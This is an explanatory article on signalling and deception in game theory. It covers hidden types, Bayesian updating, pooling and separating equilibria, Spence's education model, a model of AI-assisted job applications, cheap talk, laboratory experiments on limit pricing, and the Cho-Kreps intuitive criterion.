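# Deception and signalling in repeated and sequential games: how hidden types imitate each other and why behaviour may not reveal them

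## Hidden types, observed moves and Bayesian beliefs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Its work on signalling and deception deals with players who know something about themselves that others would like to know. For example, a firm knows its own costs, while its rival has to guess them. A visitor who asks to enter a building knows why, but the guard does not. The player with the private knowledge is called the informed player. The other player, called the observer, tries to infer the hidden facts from the informed player's behaviour.

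That reasoning is routine only if the informed player ignores the observer. Often the player gains when the observer misreads it, so it may copy what a different type would do, and an observer who knows this has to give less weight to what it sees. The central problem is how much behaviour can still reveal. Economists worked out most of the basic theory after 1967, with markets and bargaining in mind, and later work applied it to guards, inspectors and computer networks.

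### A lottery over types

Until the late 1960s, game theorists had no workable way to model such situations. Suppose two firms, A and B, compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. A's best price depends on what A believes about B's costs, what A thinks B believes about A's costs, what A thinks B thinks A believes about B's costs, and so on. A full model needs a probability distribution over costs, then a distribution over those distributions, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the field's slow progress and proposed a way to avoid it.

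Harsanyi modelled this uncertainty as a lottery. Before anyone moves, chance (which game theorists call "nature") draws a type for each player. A type is a full description of what the player privately knows about itself, including its aims, its resources and how much it knows about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but all players know the probabilities behind the draw. A single distribution over types then replaces the endless stack of beliefs about beliefs. Ignorance of the other side's payoffs becomes ignorance of an earlier move in the game, much like not knowing which cards an opponent holds, and game theory already had methods for that.

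Types can differ in ability as well as aims. Harsanyi treated a player who lacks an option as one who has it but would receive a ruinous payoff from using it. The same method covers a player who always follows a fixed strategy. Most signalling games are simpler than Harsanyi's general case because only one player has more than one possible type. In the simplest version, that player is either hostile or benign. The observer's prior is the probability it assigns to each type before seeing a move, and its posterior is the probability it assigns afterwards.

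There is more than one way to picture the lottery. In one, the game draws its player from a population, so a prior of 0.3 means that three in ten of those drawn are hostile. Harsanyi thought this best represented the social process behind a real encounter. Reinhard Selten suggested another picture to him, in which each type is a separate person who chooses a plan in advance, and the lottery then decides whose plan is used. Harsanyi argued that the two are essentially equivalent. Selten's version makes it easier to see that a hostile visitor's best plan depends on what a benign visitor would have done, even though no benign visitor is present. This happens because the observer cannot tell which type it faces.

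The device requires all the players' beliefs to derive from one shared distribution. Harsanyi called such beliefs consistent, and he accepted that real beliefs may not be. For example, a guard may think that one visitor in a hundred is hostile, while the visitor is certain that the guard thinks one in five is. The basic model cannot represent these two beliefs together.

### What a move reveals

In a game with types, a strategy specifies a move, or a probability distribution over moves, for every type the player might be and every possible history of play. The player uses only the part for its own type. The observer needs the whole strategy to interpret a move, because what the move reveals depends on what the other types would have done after the same history.

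Bayes' rule turns the strategy and the move into a new belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of hostile divided by the probability of benign:

odds after the move = odds before the move × (probability of the move if hostile ÷ probability of the move if benign)

The factor in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that the prior is 1/2, that 60% of hostile players and 90% of benign players make move A, and that the rest make move B.

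| Move | If hostile | If benign | Overall | Posterior that the player is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 75% | 0.4 |
| B | 40% | 10% | 25% | 0.8 |

The odds start at 1 to 1. Move A multiplies them by 0.6/0.9, giving 2 to 3, or a probability of 0.4. Move B multiplies them by 0.4/0.1, giving 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. If the player moves again, the observer multiplies again, using the probabilities of the new move given everything so far. With the same percentages in every round, one B outweighs three As but not four.

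A move affects the observer's belief only through its likelihood ratio. If 90% of each type make some move, the ratio is 1 and the observer's belief does not change, however friendly or alarming the move may look. How common a move is does not determine how informative it is.

The posteriors also average out to the prior. The observer expects A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, and 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. A sequence of beliefs with this property is called a martingale, and Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, describe the property as fundamental to Bayesian updating. It means that observers cannot expect new information to shift their own beliefs in a particular direction on average. If an observer expected the next move to make it more suspicious, it should already be more suspicious.

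This average is taken over both types. For a given type, the expected posterior moves towards the truth. The observer's expected posterior that the player is hostile is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56 if the player is in fact hostile, and 0.44 if the player is benign. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove the general result that the expected posterior on the true state never falls below the prior. This holds only on average. In the example, 60% of hostile players make move A and leave the observer less suspicious than before. Francetich and Kreps give a starker example, in which a die is probably fair but may be loaded to show five slightly too often. If it is loaded, a single throw still has an 80% chance of making the loaded hypothesis look less likely.

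Francetich and Kreps show that, even over a long run, the probability that bad luck pushes belief in the true type below a given level is at most the logarithm of the prior divided by the logarithm of that level. For a prior of 1/2 and a level of 0.01, this bound is about 15%. The reciprocal of the belief in the true type never rises on average, which gives a tighter bound of 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 2%.

The informed player knows its own type, so a hostile player expects the observer's suspicion to end at 0.56, while the observer expects 0.5. Kartik and colleagues show that someone who disagrees with an observer expects better evidence to pull the observer further towards their own view. This result requires some conditions on the ordering of beliefs and evidence, which always hold when there are only two types. A hostile player that wanted only to keep the observer's average suspicion low would therefore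 dislike every improvement in the evidence.

But players usually care about what the observer does, not about average suspicion, and the averaging property protects the observer's decisions much less than one might hope. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a judge who starts with a 30% probability of guilt and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result honestly. To maximise convictions, the prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. An incriminating result then occurs 60% of the time and raises the judge's probability of guilt to 1/2, just enough to convict. The other result proves innocence, so the average probability is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as at the start. The judge therefore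 convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% are innocent and making no error of inference. The prosecutor is helped by being legally bound to the chosen investigation, an advantage that an informed player in a signalling game usually lacks.

### Where the likelihoods come from

All these guarantees assume that the observer has the right percentages. Someone can estimate the percentages for a die by throwing it ten thousand times and counting. In a game, the 60% and the 90% are the informed player's strategy, which the player chooses based partly on how the observer will react. If the observer starts turning away everyone who makes move B, hostile players have a reason to make B less often, and the 40% used to calculate the posterior of 0.8 becomes outdated. Past records don't solve this problem, because they come from players who faced a different reaction.

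Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, gives an example of a belief that leads to behaviour that makes it false. A firm considering entry to a market is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the incumbent cannot tell which. The incumbent earns 50 if it shares the market, 60 if it fights a weak entrant and 0 if it fights a strong one. If the incumbent believes that only strong firms enter, it shares the market with any entrant. A weak firm that foresees this will also enter, which makes the belief false. If the incumbent instead expects both types to enter, it learns nothing from entry. Fighting would earn it 30 on average, so it still shares and earns 50. Both types therefore choose to enter, as the incumbent expected.

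### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Players' strategies and beliefs depend on each other, so game theorists solve for both together. The older idea of a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', ignores beliefs and allows empty threats. Rasmusen shows this by lowering the incumbent's payoff from fighting a weak entrant from 60 to 1, so that the incumbent always does better by not fighting. Yet it is still a Nash equilibrium for the incumbent to threaten a fight and for every entrant to stay away, because the incumbent never has to carry out the threat. The usual remedy is subgame perfection, which requires best replies in every part of the game that could stand as a game on its own. It has no effect here because, as Manea points out in *Game Theory*, a set of MIT lecture notes, hidden types leave only one such part, the whole game.

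Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, ruled out empty threats by attaching a belief to every point at which a player has to choose, including points that play should never reach, and requiring each choice to be optimal for the rest of the game given that belief. The incumbent's threat to fight fails this requirement because no belief about the entrant makes fighting better than sharing.

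Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is the version in commonest use. It consists of a strategy for each player and a set of beliefs that together meet two conditions:

1. At every point in the game, each player's strategy for the remainder is a best reply to the others' strategies, given its beliefs.
2. Beliefs follow from the prior and the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

The second condition is qualified because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero after an off-path move, which is a move that no type makes in the equilibrium. Definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium differ mainly in what they require after such moves. Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium*, supplied the standard conditions for games with finitely many moves, where everyone sees every action and the players' types are independent. Outside that class,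 the term is less precisely defined than its wide use suggests. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, complains that some articles name it as their solution concept without defining it.

The definition can be used to check a proposed solution, but it doesn't show how to find one. Rasmusen advises guessing a plausible set of strategies, filling in the beliefs, and checking whether anyone would gain by doing something else. Several quite different guesses may pass this check. The definition also assumes that the observer knows how each type plays. This is a strong assumption for a defender who has just met a new adversary, and neither of the two conditions specifies how the defender would learn it.

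### The visitor and the defender

In a small game that combines these elements, nature draws a visitor, who is hostile with probability *p* and benign otherwise. The visitor knows its type and makes either a large request or an ordinary one. A large request ends the game. A hostile visitor gets 2 from it and reveals its type, while a benign visitor has no use for it and loses 1. The defender sees the request but not the type. After an ordinary request, the defender either trusts the visitor or blocks it.

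| Request | Defender's reply | Hostile visitor gets | Benign visitor gets | Defender gets if visitor is hostile | Defender gets if visitor is benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | none | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | trust | 5 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Ordinary | block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The defender wants to trust benign visitors, but one mistake loses it as much as three good decisions gain. A benign visitor gets either 3 or 0 from an ordinary request and always loses 1 from a large one, so a large request reveals that the visitor is hostile. A hostile visitor can reveal itself with a large request and get a guaranteed 2, or imitate a benign visitor with an ordinary request and get either 5 or 0.

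An ordinary request is harder to interpret. If a hostile visitor makes one with probability *q*, and a benign visitor always does, the posterior probability that the visitor is hostile is *pq* ÷ (*pq* + 1 − *p*). If the prior *p* is 1/2, the posterior stays at 0.5 when *q* = 1, falls to about 0.17 when *q* = 0.2, and is 0 when *q* = 0, so the defender is certain the visitor is benign. The defender sees the same request in all three cases and cannot observe *q*, which the hostile visitor chooses according to how likely it thinks the defender is to trust.

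## When different types act differently and when they act alike

The hostile visitor compares what it gains if the defender takes it for a benign visitor with what it gives up by making a benign visitor's request. In all signalling games, a type imitates another when it gains more from being misread than it loses by making the other type's move. That loss includes any payoff the player forgoes, such as the 2 that a hostile visitor could have had from a large request.

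### Three kinds of equilibrium

Game theorists classify equilibria by how much the moves reveal about the players' types. In a separating equilibrium, each type makes a different move, so the move reveals the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types make the same move, so the observer keeps its prior belief. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, call any other equilibrium semi-separating, which is also known as partial pooling. Typically, the types play differently but share some moves, so a shared move changes the observer's belief without fully revealing the type. With three types, for example, two may make the same move while the third makes a different one.

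Suppose one type, the imitator, wants the observer to mistake it for another, the sought-after type. Whether it imitates that type depends on how much better the observer would treat it after making that mistake than after recognising it.

| Equilibrium | How often the imitator makes the sought-after type's move | Condition for the imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Separating | Never | Passing for the sought-after type would gain it no more than the move costs |
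| Pooling | Always | The treatment given to an average member of the population gains it at least what the move costs |
| Partial pooling | Sometimes | The treatment that follows the shared move gains it exactly what the move costs |

The sought-after type must also find its own move worth making. Imitation tends to become less rewarding as it spreads, because an observer who expects more imitators responds less generously to the move they copy. Imitation can therefore stop partway, with some members of a type copying the move and others not.

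### The visitor example solved

Benign visitors always make ordinary requests. The two unknowns are the probability *q* that a hostile visitor also makes an ordinary request and the probability *t* that the defender trusts a visitor who makes one.

A hostile visitor gets 5*t* on average from an ordinary request and 2 from a large one, so it imitates if *t* is above 2/5. If the defender's posterior that the visitor is hostile is *μ*, the defender gets (1 − *μ*) − 3*μ* = 1 − 4*μ* on average from trusting and 0 from blocking, so it trusts if *μ* is below 1/4.

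Separation is not an equilibrium, whatever the defender's prior. If hostile visitors made only large requests, an ordinary request would prove that the visitor was benign, and the defender would trust it. A hostile visitor could then get 5 instead of 2 by making an ordinary request.

Now suppose one visitor in five is hostile. If all the hostile visitors imitate, the defender learns nothing from an ordinary request and the posterior stays at 1/5. This is below 1/4, so the defender trusts everyone and earns 1/5 per visit on average, which is better than turning everyone away. Hostile visitors get 5 and have no reason to change. Both types therefore make the same request, and the defender knowingly lets the hostile ones through.

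This arrangement fails at a prior of 1/2. If all hostile visitors imitated, the posterior would be 1/2 and the defender would block, so imitators would get 0 instead of the 2 they could get by not imitating. Never imitating fails too, so hostile visitors must imitate some of the time. They will do this only if both requests give them the same payoff, which requires 5*t* = 2, so the defender trusts with probability 2/5. The defender will randomise only if its posterior is exactly 1/4. Setting *q* ÷ (*q* + 1) equal to 1/4 gives *q* = 1/3.

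In this equilibrium the two types behave very differently. Benign visitors always make the ordinary request, while hostile ones make it a third of the time. Overall, two thirds of visits bring an ordinary request, and one in four of those comes from a hostile visitor. The defender knows these rates but still has no reason to prefer trusting an ordinary request to blocking it, because hostile visitors imitate benign ones just often enough to make the two equally good. Its average payoff is 0, the same as if it blocked every ordinary request. The other third of visits bring a large request, which reveals that the visitor is hostile, but the defender has no reply to it.

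When the prior *p* is above 1/4, a more hostile population does not make an ordinary request more suspicious, because hostile visitors imitate less often as *p* rises. Their equilibrium rate of imitation is (1 − *p*) ÷ (3*p*). If nine visitors in ten are hostile, only about one hostile visitor in 27 imitates, and the posterior after an ordinary request is still 1/4.

If a hostile visitor could gain 10 from misplaced trust instead of 5, it would still imitate a third of the time, because the defender's payoffs fix that rate. The defender would trust less often, with probability 1/5, and this would reduce the benign visitor's average payoff from 1.2 to 0.6.

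### Education as a costly signal

The benign visitor in this example can't prove that it is benign, because anything it does is easy enough for a hostile visitor to copy. Separating the types requires a move that is worthwhile for the sought-after type but not for an imitator. Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market is the classic account of such a move.

Suppose that half the workers produce 1 and half produce 2, and that employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. Employers can see a worker's level of education, *y*, but not their productivity. Education adds nothing to output in this model. It costs a low-productivity worker *y* and a high-productivity worker *y*/2, perhaps because the same abilities help with studying and working.

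Suppose employers pay 2 to workers with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Low-productivity workers get 1 with no education and 2 − *y* by imitating, so they have no reason to imitate if *y* is at least 1. High-productivity workers get 2 − *y*/2 by studying, which is at least 1 if *y* is at most 2. Any required level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the types and makes the employers' beliefs correct.

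Separation does not always benefit even the workers it identifies as highly productive. At *y* = 1, the lowest separating level, high-productivity workers end up with 1.5. If nobody studied and employers paid everyone the average product, both groups would get 1.5, whereas low-productivity workers get only 1 under separation. If more than half the workers had high productivity, both groups would do better without the signal.

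The same model also has equilibria of the other two kinds. Suppose a quarter of workers have high productivity, and employers treat anyone without the expected education as a low-productivity worker. If the expected level is 1/4, everyone studies and earns the average product of 1.25. If it is 1/2, all the high-productivity workers and a third of the others study, so half of those who study have high productivity and the wage is 1.5. Low-productivity workers then net 1 whether or not they study. If the expected level is 1 or more, only high-productivity workers study. How much education reveals in this model depends on what employers expect, and choosing among such equilibria requires further assumptions about unexpected moves.

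Separation depends on the difference in costs between the types. At every level, a little more of the signal must cost the sought-after type less than it costs the imitator, a requirement economists call single crossing. The name comes from a graph of wages against education, on which a curve joining equally attractive combinations for one type crosses the other type's curve only once. If both types paid *y*, deterring imitators would require a level of at least 1 and high-productivity workers would accept at most 1, so separation would be possible only at exactly 1, where everyone would be indifferent. If high-productivity workers paid twice as much as the others, no level would separate the types.

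### Signals that AI makes easier to copy

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, November 2026) extends Spence's model to a case in which the imitator can buy help. Applicants of low or high ability submit a piece of work, such as a cover letter. The employer sees its quality but not how the applicant produced it. An AI provider charges a membership fee and a price for use, and users still have to edit what the tool produces. The tool saves low-ability applicants more effort per unit of quality, so the fee becomes worth paying at a lower quality of work for them than for high-ability applicants.

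Spence's numbers can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose a low-ability applicant is worth 1 and a high-ability applicant is worth 2, and each unit of quality produced without help costs them 1 and 1/2 respectively. Membership for the tool costs 0.45, with no further charge for use. The tool can assist with the first two units, and editing costs a low-ability applicant 0.1 per unit and a high-ability applicant 0.05. Each applicant picks the cheaper method.

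| Quality | Cost to low ability | Cost to high ability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 2.3 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The tool makes single crossing fail between qualities of 0.5 and 1, because in that range a low-ability applicant has already paid the fee and improves the letter for 0.1 per unit, while a high-ability applicant still writes by hand at 0.5 per unit. Without the tool, the difference in the last column would grow steadily, and a quality of 1 would be enough to separate the types.

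Suppose that 60% of applicants have high ability and that everyone submits work of quality 0.5. The employer values each applicant at 1.6. A low-ability applicant nets 1.1, more than the 1 they would get by revealing their type. A high-ability applicant nets 1.35. Vaccari assumes that employers attribute an unexpected application to the type with more to gain from sending it. A high-ability applicant can therefore stand out only by raising quality until their cost advantage over a low-ability applicant is larger than it was at 0.5, which happens only above 2.3. That would cost them at least 0.70 and leave them with at most 1.30, so they submit 0.5 like everyone else.

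Making imitation easier can do harm even when it hides no one's type. If only half the applicants had high ability, being recognised as one of them would be worth more, and the two types would no longer submit the same work. High-ability applicants would submit work of quality 2.35 at a cost of 0.725, up from quality 1 at a cost of 0.5 before the tool existed, and the employer would learn only what it learned before. In the full model, Vaccari finds that AI assistance can lower overall welfare in this way while ability remains fully revealed.

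Partial pooling can also persist when full pooling does not. As some low-ability applicants leave the pool, the employer thinks better of those who remain, so a high-ability applicant has less to gain by leaving. Vaccari proves that for some prices, partial pooling is the only equilibrium consistent with the assumption about unexpected applications. An employer therefore cannot conclude that applications fully reveal ability just because applicants no longer all send the same one.

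The membership fee makes the two types start using the tool at different points. Vaccari finds that competition between providers with the same, already developed technology drives the fee to zero, and the types then separate. Both types pay the same price for each unit of assistance, so high-ability applicants, who need less editing, again have the lower total cost. If providers still have to pay for development, however, the market may support only one, which can profit from selling to low-ability applicants when the two types pool.

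Vaccari's results are theoretical, and the size of the effect depends on costs that nobody has measured for this model. Vaccari cites field evidence consistent with the direction of the effect from Galdin and Silbert and from Cui and co-authors, who found that written applications have come to reveal less. Cui and co-authors also found that employers were turning to work histories, which are harder to improve with a writing tool.

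### Messages that cost nothing

Plain words are at the far end of this scale. If a visitor could announce that it was benign, a hostile visitor would announce the same thing, so the defender would ignore the announcement. When any type can send any message without penalty, messages can carry information only if different types want different responses.

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information one player communicates to another when their interests partly agree. In their model, an informed player knows a number and sends a message about it to an observer, who then chooses an action. The message itself doesn't affect either player's payoff. Both want a higher action when the number is higher, but the informed player always wants a somewhat higher action than the observer does. For example, an adviser might always want slightly more spending than the person they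 advise.

Suppose the number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The observer wants its action to match the number, the informed player wants the action to be 0.1 higher, and each player's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the action and the one they want. The observer can't trust exact reports, because the informed player would overstate the number. But the informed player can credibly say "low" if the number is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The observer responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. An informed player whose number is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both actions, so those with lower numbers prefer to say "low" and those with higher numbers prefer to say "high". With a gap of 0.1 between the actions the two players want, no equilibrium has more than two informative messages.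 If the gap is 0.25 or more, messages convey no information.

Most misreporting exposes the liar to audits, requires forged paperwork or causes discomfort. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a lying cost that grows with the size of the lie. In the equilibria Kartik studies, low types reveal themselves and high types pool in one or more groups. Almost every type claims to be higher than it is. The observer expects this and discounts the claims, so a player who told the truth would seem lower than it was. A higher lying cost brings play closer to honest separation, but separation is never complete if there is a highest possible claim, because players near the top run out of room to exaggerate.

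Conflict of interest has a different effect when the informed player can commit in advance to a rule for what it will disclose, as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example does. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) characterises the best rule for an informed player facing an observer who wants to guess the truth. The informed player reveals everything if the two have identical interests and nothing if their interests are exactly opposed. The simplest setting for the cases in between has two possible types, one more common than the other, and an observer who would guess the common type if it heard nothing.

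| When the informed player gains from a wrong guess | Its best disclosure rule |
|---|---|
| Never | Reveal the type |
| When the type is rare, and at least as much as when it is common | Reveal nothing |
| When the type is common, and more than when it is rare | Reveal part of the truth, by randomising |

The prosecutor belongs in the last row, because most defendants are innocent and the best investigation mixes some of them in with the guilty. Kazıklı and colleagues call this kind of mixing misinformation and distinguish it from information hiding, in which the informed player uses one message for several possibilities but never randomises. They prove that partial disclosure of either sort helps the informed player only if that player's expected payoff jumps at some belief. Such jumps occur where a slight change in belief changes the observer's action, as at the judge's threshold of 1/2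 or the defender's of 1/4.

These results do not carry over to a player who cannot commit to a strategy. A visitor that could commit to imitating exactly a third of the time when hostile would leave the defender's posterior at 1/4, as before, and the defender would be indifferent. Kazıklı and colleagues assume that an indifferent observer does what the informed player prefers, so the defender would always trust. The hostile visitor's average payoff would rise from 2 to 3. Without the commitment, a hostile visitor facing certain trust would imitate every time, and the defender would stop trusting it.

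### How people learn to imitate

Equilibrium analysis describes where play could settle, but not whether real people would get there. David Cooper, Susan Garvin and John Kagel tested this in the 1990s with a market game based on a model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. One player, a monopolist whose costs are high or low with equal probability, chooses an output from 1 to 7. The other, a potential entrant, sees the output but not the costs and decides whether to enter the market. The entrant earns more by entering only if the monopolist's costs are high, and both types of monopolist earn more if the entrant stays out.

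A monopolist that ignored the entrant would make the myopic choice, which is an output of 2 if its costs are high and 4 if they are low. A high-cost monopolist can imitate a low-cost one by raising its output to 4. A low-cost monopolist can distinguish itself by choosing 6 or 7, which are so expensive for a high-cost firm that it would do better with 2 whatever the entrant does. Economists call such behaviour limit pricing, because raising output lowers the price, which may keep rivals out.

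The experiment used two sets of payoffs for the entrant. In one, an entrant who learned nothing from the output would earn 250 on average by staying out and 187 by entering, so pooling could deter entry. In the other, such an entrant would earn 250 by staying out and 350 by entering, which ruled out any equilibrium where both types always chose the same output. The priors of 1/5 and 1/2 in the visitor example created the same contrast, but here the payoffs changed rather than the prior.

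*Signalling and Adaptive Learning in an Entry Limit Pricing Game* (Cooper, Garvin and Kagel, 1997) reports that play developed in stages. Monopolists at first chose output without regard to the threat of entry. Entrants learned to enter after low outputs, so high-cost monopolists tried to pool with low-cost ones by imitating their output. Where pooling could not last, low-cost monopolists later moved away from the shared output. When both pooling and separating equilibria existed, the history of play determined which one emerged. A model of gradual learning from experience reproduced the main features of the data.

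Later sessions of the same game show how quickly this happened. Cooper and Kagel (2004), in *Learning and Transfer in Signaling Games*, ran sessions with 12 to 16 students, who usually played 36 games, changing partners each game and swapping roles after every six. After each game, everyone could see the monopolist's type, the output and the entrant's response for every pair.

With the payoffs that allowed pooling, high-cost monopolists chose an output of 3, 4 or 5 in 47% of cases during the first twelve games. By the last twelve games of the first session, this share had risen to 63%, and 54% of all their choices were exactly 4. Each subject played as a high-cost monopolist only about three times in twelve games, so imitation became the usual choice after a few attempts. The incentive to imitate was clear even in the first twelve games, when entrants were 36.5 percentage points more likely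 to enter after output 2 than after output 4. A gap of 13 points was enough to make imitation profitable.

Pooling was still incomplete among subjects who came back for further sessions. In their last twelve games with these payoffs, 60% of high-cost choices and 90% of low-cost choices were at output 4. By Bayes' rule, seeing a 4 lowered the probability of high costs from 50% to about 40%. Staying out was the right response at either probability, and entrants did so more than nine times in ten after seeing a 4.

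Separation took much longer to learn. With the payoffs that ruled out full pooling, low-cost monopolists chose outputs above 4 in only 8.5% of cases during their first twelve games. They had little reason to do so until high-cost monopolists started imitating them and entrants started entering after an output of 4. When subjects returned about a week later, low-cost monopolists chose outputs above 4 in 40% of cases during the first twelve games. Outputs 5 and 6 each became more common than 4 only in the second half of that session.

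Experience of imitating helped people learn to separate. Cooper and Kagel switched one group from the pooling payoffs to the other payoffs. Over the next twelve games, the group's low-cost monopolists went above 4 in 26% of cases, up from 5% just before the switch. A learner who only extrapolated from past entry rates would not have reacted so fast. Cooper and Kagel estimate that the share of subjects who worked out how entrants would respond to their new payoffs rose from 19% in the first session to 32% among those who returned.

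The wording of the instructions affects these speeds. Subjects who played with the pooling payoffs read about "existing firms" and "other firms", while many in the earlier experiments read only about "A players" and "B players". Cooper and Kagel (2001), in *The Impact of Meaningful Context on Strategic Play in Signaling Games*, found that realistic labels made high-cost monopolists imitate more in early rounds, but the difference faded with experience. Limit pricing also developed faster in Cooper, Garvin and Kagel (1997), *Adaptive Learning vs. Equilibrium Refinements in an Entry Limit Pricing Game*, when entrants could more easily recognise that the highest outputs made no sense for a high-cost firm.

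The students also had information that a real defender may lack. They learned the true type after every game and saw a record of what everyone else had done, so the percentages needed for Bayes' rule were on the screen. How quickly they learned is better evidence of how fast people learn from full feedback than of how fast a guard would learn about visitors whose motives may never be revealed.

Partial pooling is the hardest kind of equilibrium to reach by learning. In one such equilibrium of the second version of the market game, low-cost monopolists always choose 5, while high-cost ones choose 5 a fifth of the time and 2 otherwise. Entrants who see a 5 should then put the probability of high costs at 1/6, and they enter with probability 0.11. Cooper and Kagel (2001) report that this equilibrium arose in a significant number of computer simulations of learning. Sahitaj and colleagues tested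 four standard learning algorithms on small signalling games. All four reliably reached equilibrium in games with a single separating equilibrium where each player would lose by changing its move. But in games whose only equilibrium was partial pooling, three failed to settle on it, and the fourth did so only from some starting points.

The visitor example suggests why. At the equilibrium for a prior of 1/2, neither side loses anything by changing how often it imitates or trusts, so nothing immediately corrects a small drift. If the defender becomes a little more trusting, hostile visitors do better by imitating, and imitation becomes more common. The defender then does better by blocking, which removes the benefit of imitating, and trust becomes attractive again. During such a cycle, hostile visitors may imitate much more or much less than a third of the time.

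## What an observer can infer from an unexpected move

When one visitor in five is hostile, no visitor makes a large request. The defender does not need to interpret such a request, because it would end the game. In many other games, the observer has to respond to a move that no type makes in equilibrium. Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after such a move, so the observer may hold any belief, including one that deters every type from making the move.

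Rasmusen's entry game, in which weak and strong firms are equally common, has one equilibrium in which both types enter and another in which both stay out. They stay out because the incumbent would believe that any entrant was weak with probability 0.9. It would therefore fight, since fighting would earn it 54 on average and sharing the market would earn it 50. The belief makes sense only if weak firms enter by mistake nine times as often as strong ones, and Rasmusen sees no justification for the belief. But because nobody enters, the incumbent never gets the chance to find out that it is wrong.

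### Beer and quiche

In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test for such beliefs in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). In their main example, the informed player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The player has beer or quiche for breakfast in front of an observer, who then decides whether to fight a duel. Strong types prefer beer and weak types prefer quiche. For either type, the preferred breakfast is worth 1 and avoiding a duel is worth 2.

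| Breakfast | Observer's reply | Strong type gets | Weak type gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | no duel | 3 | 2 |
| Beer | duel | 1 | 0 |
| Quiche | no duel | 2 | 3 |
| Quiche | duel | 0 | 1 |

The observer gets a payoff of 1 for duelling a weak player or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. It therefore duels when it thinks the player is more likely to be weak than strong.

The types cannot separate. If only weak players ate quiche, the observer would duel anyone who ate it, and a weak player would switch to beer to get 2 instead of 1. If only weak players drank beer, they would face a duel and get 0, so they would switch to quiche. That leaves two pooling equilibria:

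- Everyone has beer, and the observer would duel anyone who ate quiche. Strong players get 3 and weak players get 2.
- Everyone has quiche, and the observer would duel anyone who drank beer. Strong players get 2 and weak players get 3.

The quiche equilibrium depends on a strange belief. To duel a beer drinker, the observer must think the player is weak with probability at least 1/2. The prior odds of weak to strong are 1 to 9, so the observer must believe that weak players are at least nine times as likely as strong ones to switch to beer, even though weak players dislike beer.

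Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion removes the quiche equilibrium in six steps:

1. Everyone expects the quiche equilibrium, so a weak player can count on 3 and a strong player on 2.
2. A weak player could get at most 2 from beer, so it cannot gain by switching, whatever the observer believes.
3. A strong player could get 3 from beer, so it might gain.
4. The observer knows this and assumes that nobody knowingly makes a losing move. After seeing beer, it puts probability 0 on the weak type.
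5. An observer who is certain that the player is strong does not duel.
6. A strong player foresees this and switches to beer, which ends the equilibrium.

The beer equilibrium passes the same test. A weak player gets 2 there and could get 3 by switching to quiche, while a strong player already gets 3 and would get less by switching. The observer can reasonably take a quiche eater to be weak, so its threat to duel remains credible.

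Wolitzky's MIT notes on signalling games (*Lecture 3*, 2024) give the general rule. For each move that no type makes in equilibrium, the observer rules out every type whose equilibrium payoff is higher than the most it could get from that move, provided the observer's reply is optimal under some belief. The equilibrium fails if some type would be sure to gain from the move once the observer believes that only the remaining types could have made it.

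In Spence's education model with two types, only one equilibrium survives. If employers in the earlier example require 1.5 units of education, a worwho stops at 1.2 has made an unexpected move. A low-productivity worker would net at most 0.8 from it, less than the 1 available with no education, so employers should infer that this worker is high-productivity and pay 2. The same reasoning applies to any level above 1, so high-productivity workers study no more than 1 unit. Pooling equilibria also fail, because high-productivity workers can always study enough beyond the shared level that no low-productivity worker would follow, even for a wage of 2.

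### Which type has more to gain

Often both types could gain from an unexpected move, and the intuitive criterion then excludes neither. Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel developed a finer comparison, which appears in Banks (1986), *Signaling Games*. In one of its examples, a defendant knows whether they were careful or negligent and offers a low or a high settlement. The plaintiff either accepts the offer or goes to court, where the judge learns which the defendant was.

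| Offer | Plaintiff's reply | Careful defendant gets | Negligent defendant gets | Plaintiff gets if defendant is careful | Plaintiff gets if defendant is negligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | accept | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Low | reject | −6 | −11 | 0 | 5 |
| High | accept | −5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| High | reject | −6 | −11 | 0 | 5 |

In one equilibrium, all defendants offer 5 because the plaintiff would reject an offer of 3. Rejecting makes sense if the plaintiff thinks there is at least a 3/5 probability that the low offer comes from a negligent defendant. The intuitive criterion does not exclude this belief, because either type of defendant would gain if the plaintiff accepted 3.

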